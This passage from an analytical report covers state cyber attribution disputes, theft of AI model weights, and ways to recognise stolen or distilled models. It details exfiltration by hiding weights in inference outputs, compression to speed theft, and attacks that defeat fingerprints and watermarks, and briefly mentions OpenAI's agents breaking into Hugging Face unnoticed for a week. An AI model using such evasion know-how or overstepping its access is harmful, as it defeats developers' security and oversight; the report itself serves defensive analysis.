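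CNCERT's main evidence against the NSA is shared code. One of the tools closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, in both function and detail. The newer modules have build dates from 2016 to 2018, compared with 2012 to 2013 for the older ones. But an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz in 2017, so other attackers could have copied it. The leak contained mostly finished programs rather than source code, so new modules built from the original source code would point strongly to the NSA. Outsiders would need the samples to check whether they were, and CNCERT's report only describes them.

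The intruders often logged in during the early hours in Beijing. That is daytime in Washington, but it is also when an intruder from anywhere would expect the office to be empty.

| | US and allies on Volt Typhoon | China on Volt Typhoon | China on the time centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence of the intrusions | Methods and malware fingerprints | None of its own | Dates, descriptions of tools and some server addresses |
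| Published link to the accused | Little | An alleged budget motive and old leaks | Code similar to a known NSA tool |
| Support from others | Several companies found the same group, and Chinese officials reportedly hinted at responsibility | Companies whose research it used rejected its conclusion | Leaked NSA tools allow a comparison |

China's case over the time centre is thus much stronger than its case over Volt Typhoon. It is also more detailed than most earlier Chinese accusations, which *China's cyber revenge* (SentinelOne, 2024) criticised for lacking technical proof. The Chinese company Antiy replied that SentinelOne was reducing "evidence" to one technical format and ignoring what leaks had revealed about US operations. Antiy has a point, because the leaks show that the NSA has such tools and uses them, although they do not show who carried out a particular intrusion.

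*Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) describes how the Chinese research lab Pangu matched an intrusion it had noticed in 2013 with tools from the Shadow Brokers leak. SecurityWeek reported that when China accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, its evidence included internet addresses, timing, keyboard input and operators' mistakes. Mandiant had used the same kinds of evidence against APT1. Lina Lau, an Australian researcher, compiled these Chinese claims in inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China's lense* (2025) but stressed that independent sources had not verified them.

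A guilty government and an innocent one would both deny an intrusion, so a denial is weak evidence against an attribution. Even a true counter-accusation doesn't make the original accusation false, since the United States and China, for example, could be spying on each other.

### Does naming attackers stop them?

Public attribution often interrupts attackers only temporarily. APT1 went quiet for weeks after Mandiant's report, then resumed. US prosecutors charged GRU officers in 2018, yet Germany blamed APT28, a GRU group, for an August 2024 intrusion. Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments named Volt Typhoon in May 2023, and in January 2024 the US government announced that it had removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers. The group built new relay chains, which Lumen was still tracking in 2026.

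The best evidence for deterrence comes from the years after the United States charged the five officers of Unit 61398 in May 2014. FireEye reported in 2016 that it had seen a steep fall in intrusions by Chinese groups since the middle of 2014. In September 2015, the two countries' presidents also agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. But China was reorganising its army in the same period, and the number of discovered intrusions can fall because groups hide better, even if they hack just as much. For example, if a group breaks into 100 organisations every year but the number that notice drops from 40 to 10, its recorded activity falls by 75%.

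Later evidence suggests that better hiding was at least part of the change. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022) still described Chinese theft of intellectual property "at industrial scale". Recorded Future's *Charting China’s Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) found that Chinese state operations had become stealthier over about five years, with more use of relay networks and of tools already on victims' systems. Researchers told The Record that Volt Typhoon's efforts to conceal its links to China suggested that Beijing had become more sensitive about being blamed. If so, public accusations did influence the attackers, partly by leading them to make their operations harder to detect.

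CNCERT describes a similar reaction by the NSA. The tools found at the time centre had encrypted function names and disguised modules, which the older versions lacked, but CNCERT also thought repeated exposure had left the agency struggling to innovate.

None of this rules out some deterrence, because nobody can count the intrusions that governments decided against. Accusations also support sanctions, which require a named culprit. The technical details published with them help victims find intruders, as the BRICKSTORM and Salt Typhoon advisories did, though defenders could use those details without knowing who was responsible. The claim that accusations build norms is the hardest to test, since norms develop over decades and China now makes the same kind of complaint about the United States.

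An accusation may even help the attacker. If the American officials understood the December 2024 remarks correctly, China wanted the intrusions to discourage US support for Taiwan, and they can do that only if the United States knows who is behind them.

### Would an independent body help?

*Stateless Attribution* (2017), a RAND study that Microsoft commissioned, proposed an independent investigator called the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Technical experts from companies and universities would investigate major attacks with legal and policy specialists. They would work with the victims and publish their findings and methods so that others could test them. Governments would have no formal seats, to keep them from steering the findings, but the consortium would leave any punishment to governments.

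The experiments by Leal and Musgrave suggest that the public would listen to such a body. But it would have trouble getting evidence, because victims may not want strangers in their networks and intelligence agencies would probably withhold their intercepts. The body would be most useful in cases like WannaCry, where much of the evidence was in malware that anyone could examine, and least useful against careful spies.

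The consortium would also struggle to be neutral, because many of the qualified experts work for companies with the customers and blind spots that Maschmeyer and colleagues described. If it had no Chinese or Russian members, those countries would call it a Western tool. If it had some, their governments would pressure them, and victims might be afraid to share data with them.

The consortium also could not force anyone to cooperate or accept its findings. Russia still rejects the findings of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on chemical attacks in Syria, even though that organisation has a treaty and its own inspectors.

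An organization with a more limited role could check other people's accusations instead of making its own, and report which parts it had confirmed and which it could not check. METR's review of the Hugging Face intrusion shows that outsiders can examine sensitive records on the owner's premises, at least when the owner agrees. Companies that want customers to believe them might accept such a check.

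## Why might an AI developer never learn that its weights were stolen?

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, and the model keeps working for customers. A spy who wants the model for private use also has no reason to demand a ransom or publish the copy. The developer may therefore never learn of the theft unless it detects the copying or another part of the intrusion.

### How a theft stays hidden

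If the thief keeps quiet, the developer can learn of the theft only from its own staff or from outsiders. For example, if staff noticed half of these thefts and outsiders reported a fifth of the others, the developer would never learn of 40% of the thefts (0.5 × 0.8).

Some victims discover a theft when the thief uses what was stolen, as Microsoft did with its signing key. But a thief with a model's weights can run them on private computers and never contact the developer again. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview about RAND's work on protecting weights, Nevo points out that the developer's monitoring of its users then no longer matters, and that the thief can remove the model's safeguards by further training. The thief still needs chips, some expertise and perhaps details of the model's design. Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, considers these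 requirements minor compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that the weights save.

If the developer becomes suspicious a year after the theft, its logs may be gone or altered. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for an estimated 14 months, according to Nevo. Investigators know which networks the intruders entered but not everything they copied.

### Large files in few places

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes. By contrast, the drawings of a ship engine or a description of a new training method might fit in an email.

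A developer can keep the weights on a limited set of machines and cap how much data those machines may send out, as Anthropic has said it does. If a storage server that normally sends 1 gigabyte a day to the outside world suddenly sends 2,000, even a simple alarm will catch it. There will be few false alarms because legitimate work doesn't require the server to send that much. The base-rate problem that makes a misused password so hard to spot therefore hardly arises.

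A cap on network traffic offers weaker protection if the weights are stored in many places. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to load its model onto many servers, and its engineers make more copies for testing and training. Copying the weights within the network is therefore routine, and only moving them out of it is unusual. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

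Outbound data is hardest to cap on inference servers, which run the model for customers. These servers hold the weights, and serving customers requires them to send out large volumes of data all day.

### Checking the model's answers

An intruder who controls an inference server could try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a method to limit how much data an intruder could extract this way.

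A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random. A starting number called a seed determines the choice, so anyone with the same model, question and seed can repeat it. In the proposed system, a separate, isolated server recalculates a sample of the answers and checks whether this process could have produced each token.

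The two results sometimes differ because different chips round numbers slightly differently. But more than 98% of tokens match, and when one differs, there are usually only a few plausible alternatives. An intruder has to change tokens to send hidden data, and can disguise little of it as this normal variation.

In tests on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the check limited the data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of what the channel could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. This limit holds for any hiding method and assumes an intruder who knows the system unusually well, so real intruders would probably hide less. But they could send data faster if they accepted the risk that the check would expose them.

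The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1%, while its list of results gives 0.01%. A million checks of honest answers would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading ones. The scheme fails if the intruder also controls the checking server or takes the weights by another route, such as a backup. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, present the scheme as one part of a larger system that could help a developer move from SL3 to SL4.

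### 400 days or 25

A thief does not need an exact copy of the weights. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika found that compression designed for theft, rather than for everyday use of the model, could make the files up to 16 times smaller with little loss of quality. This could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days.

Suppose a developer's servers send out 1 terabyte of answers a day, and verification limits hidden data to 0.5% of that, or 5 gigabytes.

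- Full weights: 2,000 gigabytes ÷ 5 per day = 400 days
- After 16-fold compression: 125 gigabytes ÷ 5 per day = 25 days

| | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Compressed (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole channel available, 1 terabyte a day | 2 days | 3 hours |
| With verification, 5 gigabytes a day | 400 days | 25 days |

These figures assume that the intruder controls all the servers that produce the answers, reaches the limit every day and has no other way to send the weights out. If the intruder controls only a tenth of the servers, the theft takes 250 days instead of 25. If the developer's traffic doubles, it takes 12.5 days, because a more popular model produces more traffic in which to hide the stolen data.

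The calculation also assumes that a thief can compress this model by the full factor of 16. If the developer already stores the weights in a compact form, the file is smaller to begin with, but the thief may not be able to shrink it by another factor of 16. A thief who would accept a noticeably worse model could perhaps compress it further.

If the theft takes 25 days, the developer has to find the intruder within that time to stop it. A developer that took 122 days, the median in Mandiant's espionage cases, would be in time to stop a 400-day theft but not a 25-day one. Verification is still worth having, because without it the theft would take 3 hours, which leaves almost no time to respond.

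Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a theft lasting months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model. That is a good argument if the thief is a competitor. Nevo is more worried about someone using a stolen model to cause serious harm, and for that purpose it makes little difference that the developer has since built a better one.

### Two thefts that came to light late

In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their technology. The hacker copied details from the forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company told its staff that April, and the public found out in July 2024, when The New York Times reported the breach. According to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which summarised the Times report, OpenAI had kept quiet because the hacker had taken no customer data. The company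 reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual and did not inform the FBI.

Google itself was unaware for longer. According to the US indictment, its software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains its AI models.

Google noticed a further upload in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said the files were only meant as evidence of his work. He signed a statement saying he had deleted them. Later that month, Google learned he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Google then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

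Unlike many BRICKSTORM victims, whose logs were gone, Google had records of the uploads all along, but nobody had checked them for Ding's activity. Even the alert in December did not reveal the full theft. Google discovered it only after learning, from outside its network, what an employee was doing in Beijing.

Both cases are good evidence that an AI company can miss the theft of its research secrets, or keep it quiet. The evidence is weaker for weights, because both thefts involved text, which is small and which employees handle every day. Copying 500 documents attracts much less attention than copying 2 terabytes of weights.

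### Did OpenAI notice Hacktron?

*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), published in September, describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, broke into OpenAI on 25 July 2026. They first used a flaw in image-processing software to take over the server of OpenAI's public help forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, then let them into the ChatGPT accounts of employees who had used the forum. They reached OpenAI's internal source code through one of these accounts. To prove they had access without reading anything secret, they submitted a harmless change for review.

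The published timeline (in UTC) is as follows:

- **05:00 to 06:00:** The researchers take control of the forum server.
- **08:00 to 10:00:** They report the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.
- **13:30 to 15:30:** They enter employees' accounts, submit the change, add this to their report and contact people they know at OpenAI. They then stop.
- **22:49:** OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the flaw on its side.

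The timeline includes no sign that OpenAI noticed the break-in before the first report. But the company had only a few hours to notice it, on a Saturday, and the forum ran on the servers of another company, Discourse. Because the researchers reported themselves, nobody could find out how long they would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They could still get into employees' accounts several hours after the first report, which is more telling, although a report to a bounty programme may wait in a queue before anyone reads it.

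A real thief who took the same route would have been hard to spot. The requests came from an employee's account, through Codex, the coding tool that OpenAI's staff use. The harmless change was number 1,186,742 in the repository, so one more change would have been easy to miss.

Hacktron's wider research is a better test of detection, because the companies involved had more time. The researchers looked for the same image-processing flaw at Slack, Meta and others. According to Hacktron, only Shopify noticed, although the researchers sent thousands of malformed images and crashed the programs that processed them (Trent, 2026, *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*). Other companies may have noticed and said nothing. The AI use for the whole campaign cost less than $3,000, which is within the budget of an OC2 operation on RAND's scale, but that figure excludes the researchers' skill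 and time.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) treated the break-in as evidence of how vulnerable the leading AI companies are. That is fair for source code, but the researchers did not try to reach any weights, so their success is little evidence of how well OpenAI protects them.

### How well protected are the leading developers?

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's SL3, which is not enough against capable states (summarised in Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

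Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced techniques. This is stronger evidence than an outsider's rating, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

A developer that cannot keep a state out might still notice the theft. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is some evidence of how well it monitors its own systems. Those agents did not try nearly as hard to avoid OpenAI's monitoring as a foreign intelligence service would.

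OpenAI has since described a faster system. Brockman, the company's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI now sorts almost all of its security alerts before a person sees them, and that OpenAI's models continuously search for ways an attacker could get in. This is the company's own account. Faster sorting helps when there is an alert, as there was at Hugging Face, but not when a theft sets none off.

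According to Rosen, better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former senior official at the NSA and the White House, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Rosen also wants the government to give the companies classified assessments of the threats they face, which could help them detect thefts as well as prevent them. An agency that is spying on the thieves, as the Dutch spied on Cozy Bear, might see stolen weights arrive on a foreign server even if the developer's monitoring had not detected the theft.

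### What "no known theft" is worth

There is no publicly known theft of a leading model's weights from its developer. This is fairly good evidence that no extortionist or activist has stolen any, because they would want people to know. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers in early 2023, somebody posted them online within about a week, making the leak obvious.

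The lack of public reports of stolen weights is much weaker evidence about spies. The public learns of a secret theft only if someone discovers it and someone then discloses it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. If a theft had a 50% chance of being discovered and a discovered theft had a 40% chance of becoming public, the public would hear of only one theft in five. The lack of reports would then lower the probability of a theft from 20% to about 17%. If the chances of discovery and disclosure were both 90%, it would fall to about 5%.

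A lack of reported thefts should lower the estimated probability that weights have been stolen only slightly, and it can never raise it. Anyone who thinks a theft has probably happened therefore needs other grounds. The security ratings suggest that a capable state could steal the weights if it tried, and their value gives it a reason to try. But neither is evidence that a state has done so, and a spy service might get enough of what it wants from research secrets, which are much smaller than the weights.

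### Who would have to be told?

A developer that discovers its weights were stolen does not always have to announce it. Most data breach laws protect personal information, not weights. The rules that could apply to weights differ in what triggers a report and who receives it.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules, for listed companies | The company decides that a security incident is material to investors | Four business days after that decision | The public |
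| California's SB 53, for developers of the most advanced models | Theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for companies that sign it | A serious security breach involving the model, including theft of its weights | Five days after the company becomes aware | The EU's AI Office |

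California's law would not require a report if a foreign state copied the weights and used them quietly, without causing deaths or injuries. The European code, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, covers the theft itself, but the report goes to a regulator rather than to the public. The American securities rule requires a public statement, but only from listed companies, and the US attorney general can delay it if it would endanger national security or public safety. The attorney general might well cite those grounds if the thief were a foreign intelligence service.

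The 2023 breach at OpenAI would probably not have triggered any of these duties, even if they had existed in their present form, because the company was privately owned, the hacker took no weights, and nobody was hurt.

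## Could a stolen model be recognised later?

A developer could probably recognise a stolen model if the thief published its weights, and might recognise it if the thief sold access to it. If the thief ran it in private, the developer would have nothing to examine.

Investigators can compare the suspect model's weights with the original's, look for characteristic answers (a fingerprint), or look for a mark the developer hid in the original (a watermark). A thief can make recognition harder by training the model further, compressing it, or merging it with another model by averaging their weights.

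| Method | What the investigator needs | After further training | After compression | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Usually still works | Usually still works | Works less clearly |
| Characteristic answers | Permission to ask the suspect questions | Several designs still work | Weaker | Several designs still work |
| Watermark in the weights | The suspect's weights and a secret key | Survived light training | Uncertain | Probably weaker |

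### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two companies that use the same design and data still end up with unrelated weights. A copy keeps most of the original's structure even after more training. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared several of Alibaba's Qwen models with further-trained versions and found similarity scores of at least 0.996 out of a maximum of 1.

A thief can disguise stolen weights without changing the model's behaviour, for example by reordering its internal units, or by doubling some weights and halving others to compensate. A number-by-number comparison may then fail. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply the matrices that lead into and out of each block of the model, which cancels both changes. They then subtract a pattern that all trained models of this type share and compare what remains. Related models score near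 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

They tested this on small language models with about 30 million weights. The score perfectly separated 24 pairs in which neither model descended from the other from 21 pairs in which one did, even though some descendants had lost up to 70% of their weights. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of Meta's Llama 2 and seven that other organisations had trained independently using the same design.

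The method works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width. It shows that two models share an ancestor but not which came first, so a developer also needs dated records. The statistical guarantee is also weak. If a suspect model is compared with seven unrelated models, it could score highest by chance up to one time in eight even if it is innocent. Lowering that to 1% takes 99 unrelated models of the same design, and few designs have that many. Still, a score near 1 when all the others are near 0 is stronger evidence than the formal error rate implies.

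*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method that needs the weights. It compares models' internal activity when they refuse harmful requests. In the test, it matched all 76 altered models to the right family out of six, with the narrowest margins for merged models. The test was easier than a real investigation because, as with malware, the right family was always among the candidates.

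An accuser can also fake a match when a comparison combines the weights with a text that the investigator chooses. *SELF* (2025) showed this by searching for a text that would make two unrelated models look alike, which raised their similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model. Methods that use only the weights avoid this problem.

### Testing the answers

If a suspected copy is available only as an online service, investigators have to judge it by its answers. They can look for patterns that arose naturally, such as the model's usual word choices, or for a response the developer planted in training, such as an odd reply to a secret phrase.

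The natural habits in a model's outputs are weak evidence of which model is its source. *TokenPrint* (2026) measures the similarity between different models' outputs and checks the scores against documented relationships between the models. It suggests using the results to form hypotheses about a model's ancestry, which investigators would then test with more targeted methods. *DistDNA* (2026) warns that similar answers are not enough to support a claim that weights were copied, and that a false accusation is especially likely if the true source is missing from the comparison.

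Planted responses are more specific, but the thief controls both the weights and the replies that leave the server. The thief could, for example, block strange questions or have a second model rephrase every answer. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks of this general kind that completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful to ordinary users. Most earlier tests had covered only harmless changes such as further training and merging.

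Newer designs may do better. *iSeal* (2025) adds a secret that the thief does not have. It reports that its fingerprint worked in every test under attack, while the success rate of earlier fingerprints fell to zero. Its designers ran those tests themselves, and a determined thief would look for attacks they had not considered. Compression can also weaken a planted fingerprint. In *EverTracer* (2025), removing 5% to 20% of a model's weights reduced the fingerprint's success rate to below 30% under three of four removal methods. A second measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed above 0.74. The paper calls that score strong and reliable, but it seems low for an accusation of theft.

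A developer can also "find" a mark in a suspect model that was never planted there. Suppose a mark consists of 20 answers, each counted as 0 or 1. If the developer decides in advance how to count each answer, an unrelated model that answers at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 (1 ÷ 2²⁰). But a developer who decides after seeing the answers can make any model match. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) proposes that developers register a timestamped code computed from their key before they see any suspect model, so that they cannot change the key later.

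### Marks placed in advance

A developer can also hide a message in the weights themselves. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues compared this with two other defences and judged it the most promising. One alternative was to train the model to be harder to compress, but this raised the difficulty by only 3% to 10%. The other was to keep rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, but a thief can largely undo this.

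The watermark encodes a 128-bit message by slightly changing randomly chosen weights in one layer. The message can record which data centre or server held the copy, and when. Investigators of long intrusions often don't know which server's logs to search or for what period, and they could learn both from the message in a stolen copy. Adding the mark takes about a tenth of a second on one AI chip.

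Brown and colleagues then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. This is a mild test compared with the theft the same study describes, in which a thief compresses a model 16-fold and repairs it by training on about a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the test. The researchers did not test deliberate removal of the mark either. Thakur and Khoury cite an earlier survey in which no watermark reliably survived both further training and the removal of weights. Merging should also weaken a mark, because averaging a marked model with an unmarked one halves each of the small changes that make up the mark.

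Investigators need the suspect model's weights to read this watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes another that they can read from text alone, because it makes the model slightly prefer certain words. Other models trained on the marked model's text pick up the mark too, so finding it does not prove that anyone copied the weights. The test also gave false alarms slightly more often than the intended 1% on models that had learned from an unmarked version. Even at 1%, an investigator who checked 300 innocent models would expect three false matches.

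### Miqu and Pangu

In January 2024 a language model called "miqu" appeared on the message board 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that users who tested it found it performed about as well as the best models from the French developer Mistral. Some suspected that it was a Mistral model, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed this. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model.

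Miqu shows that a developer can quickly recognise a model that anyone can download, even after compression. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the customer, but Mensch did not explain what it contained or whether Mistral had used it. The case was easy because the leaker had apparently made little effort to disguise the model and Mistral had no reason to deny owning it.

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model was harder to settle. On 4 July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measures how widely the weights vary in four kinds of matrix in each layer. This gives four curves per model, which the group compared across models.

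| Models compared | Correlation of the curves |
|---|---|
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, average | 0.927 |
| Most pairs among 12 models | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Different models within the Qwen family | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The match is striking, but the method reduces the millions of weights in each matrix to a single number, which discards most of the information that could distinguish a copy from a model with a similar design and training recipe. Some pairs within the Qwen family came close to the Pangu figure, and 12 models are too few to show how often unrelated ones reach it. The group also found similar curves in a documented case in which Alibaba had converted one of its own models in the way that Huawei allegedly had. The curves can therefore survive such a conversion, but similar curves may also arise without one.

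As a further clue, Zhang (2025) reported that Huawei's published code contained a Qwen team copyright notice. This suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, which companies often do with open software, but it is weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights.

Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model. The Decoder noted that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it. HonestAGI's evidence justifies suspicion but is not proof. Even proof of copying would not have shown an intrusion, because anyone could download Qwen2.5-14B. The dispute was about whether Huawei had been honest about where its model came from.

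### Theft or distillation?

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* notes that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with answers it gets through an ordinary account, usually in breach of the terms of use. The new model may then answer much like the original even though nobody has copied the weights.

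Comparing weights can usually distinguish a copied model from a distilled one. On Thakur and Khoury's score, distilled models appeared unrelated to their teachers because each had started from fresh random weights. A weight match is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one does not rule out theft, because a thief could distil a stolen model into a new one and then delete the stolen copy.

| What happened | Do the answers match? | Do the weights match? | What the developer's records may contain |
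|---|---|---|---|
| Someone runs a stolen copy | Closely | Yes | Traces of the intrusion |
| A competitor distils the model through accounts | Partly | No | Large numbers of requests |
| A thief distils a stolen copy into a new model | Partly | No | Traces of the intrusion |
| A service secretly forwards questions to the original | Closely | There is no copy to compare | The investigators' own test questions |

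The case in the last row happens in practice. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies without telling the customers. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anyone who tested Moonshot's service for Claude's fingerprint might have found it and concluded that Moonshot had stolen the weights. Anthropic could have ruled this out by sending the service a unique question and checking whether that question appeared in Anthropic's own logs.

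Even distillation is hard to establish from a finished model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found it easier when investigators also had an earlier version of the suspect model, because they could look for what had changed. But possible teachers may have been distilled from each other, so the suspect's answers may point to several of them. A watermark in the teacher's text helps, though *Watermark Basins* (2026) lists several things that weaken the test, including rewriting the teacher's answers before training on them.

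### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of large-scale distillation. The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly targeted, and describes fake accounts, resellers that hide where requests come from, and prompts that trick a model into revealing its reasoning. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlighted the advisory's cautious wording that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The agencies did not claim that the government had directed them.

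In its report that month, Anthropic accused seven companies: the same ones except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. Besides the 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, it attributed more than 23 million between May and July to Moonshot and 12.1 million in two weeks to DeepSeek. It also alleged that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges.

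Anthropic supported an earlier round of accusations in February with internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies, according to HEAL Security. In one case the details matched the public profiles of senior researchers at the accused company. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. The government's advisory may not be independent confirmation, since the agencies probably got some of their evidence from the American developers.

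None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, but added that distillation is common worldwide, including among American companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). With this second argument, the ministry defends distillation without denying that it happened, and does not address the alleged fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

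The accusations were harder to assess in July, when US officials said Moonshot had stolen intellectual property for its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. The September documents contain much more detail, and OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

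All of this concerns answers that American models gave to users, so it doesn't show that anyone copied the weights. If anything, it is weak evidence that these companies did not have them. A company with Claude's weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed and read the model's reasoning directly, so it would have little need for thousands of fake accounts. But a state intelligence service might hold stolen weights without sharing them with these companies.

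### Public release and private use

A developer could probably identify its stolen model easily if the thief published the weights, for instance by typing in a secret phrase to which only that model would respond. The developer could use every method, take as long as it needed and let outsiders repeat the comparison. A thief who retrains the model heavily can make this harder, but the known ways to disguise a model seem to work better against simple comparisons than against newer ones.

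The argument is weaker if the thief offers the model as an online service. The developer can query the model but cannot see its weights, and a careful host can filter the answers. The developer could still gather enough evidence to justify an investigation. A court or government might then obtain the weights, although this is unlikely if the host is in a country that will not cooperate.

The argument fails if a state uses the model only inside its own agencies, because the developer cannot query it. Recognition therefore depends heavily on what the thief does with the model. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the developer recognises 95% of stolen models whose weights become public, half of those offered as a service, and none that stay private.

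| Thief | Publishes the weights | Offers a service | Keeps it private | Chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist or criminal | 60% | 30% | 10% | 72% |
| State | 2% | 8% | 90% | 6% |

Better fingerprints would barely help the developer recognise models stolen by states. Even if it recognised every public copy and every service, it would still miss 90% of the models that states had stolen.

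A privately run stolen copy might be identified if its text became public, for example in a propaganda campaign. A watermark detectable in the text could link the campaign to the model. But the same text could have come from a customer with an ordinary account, so the developer would also have to show that its own service had not produced it. This would be easier if the developer had put a different mark in each copy and the text carried the mark of one that had never served customers. A state that used the model to analyse intercepted messages or search for software flaws would not need to publish any text.
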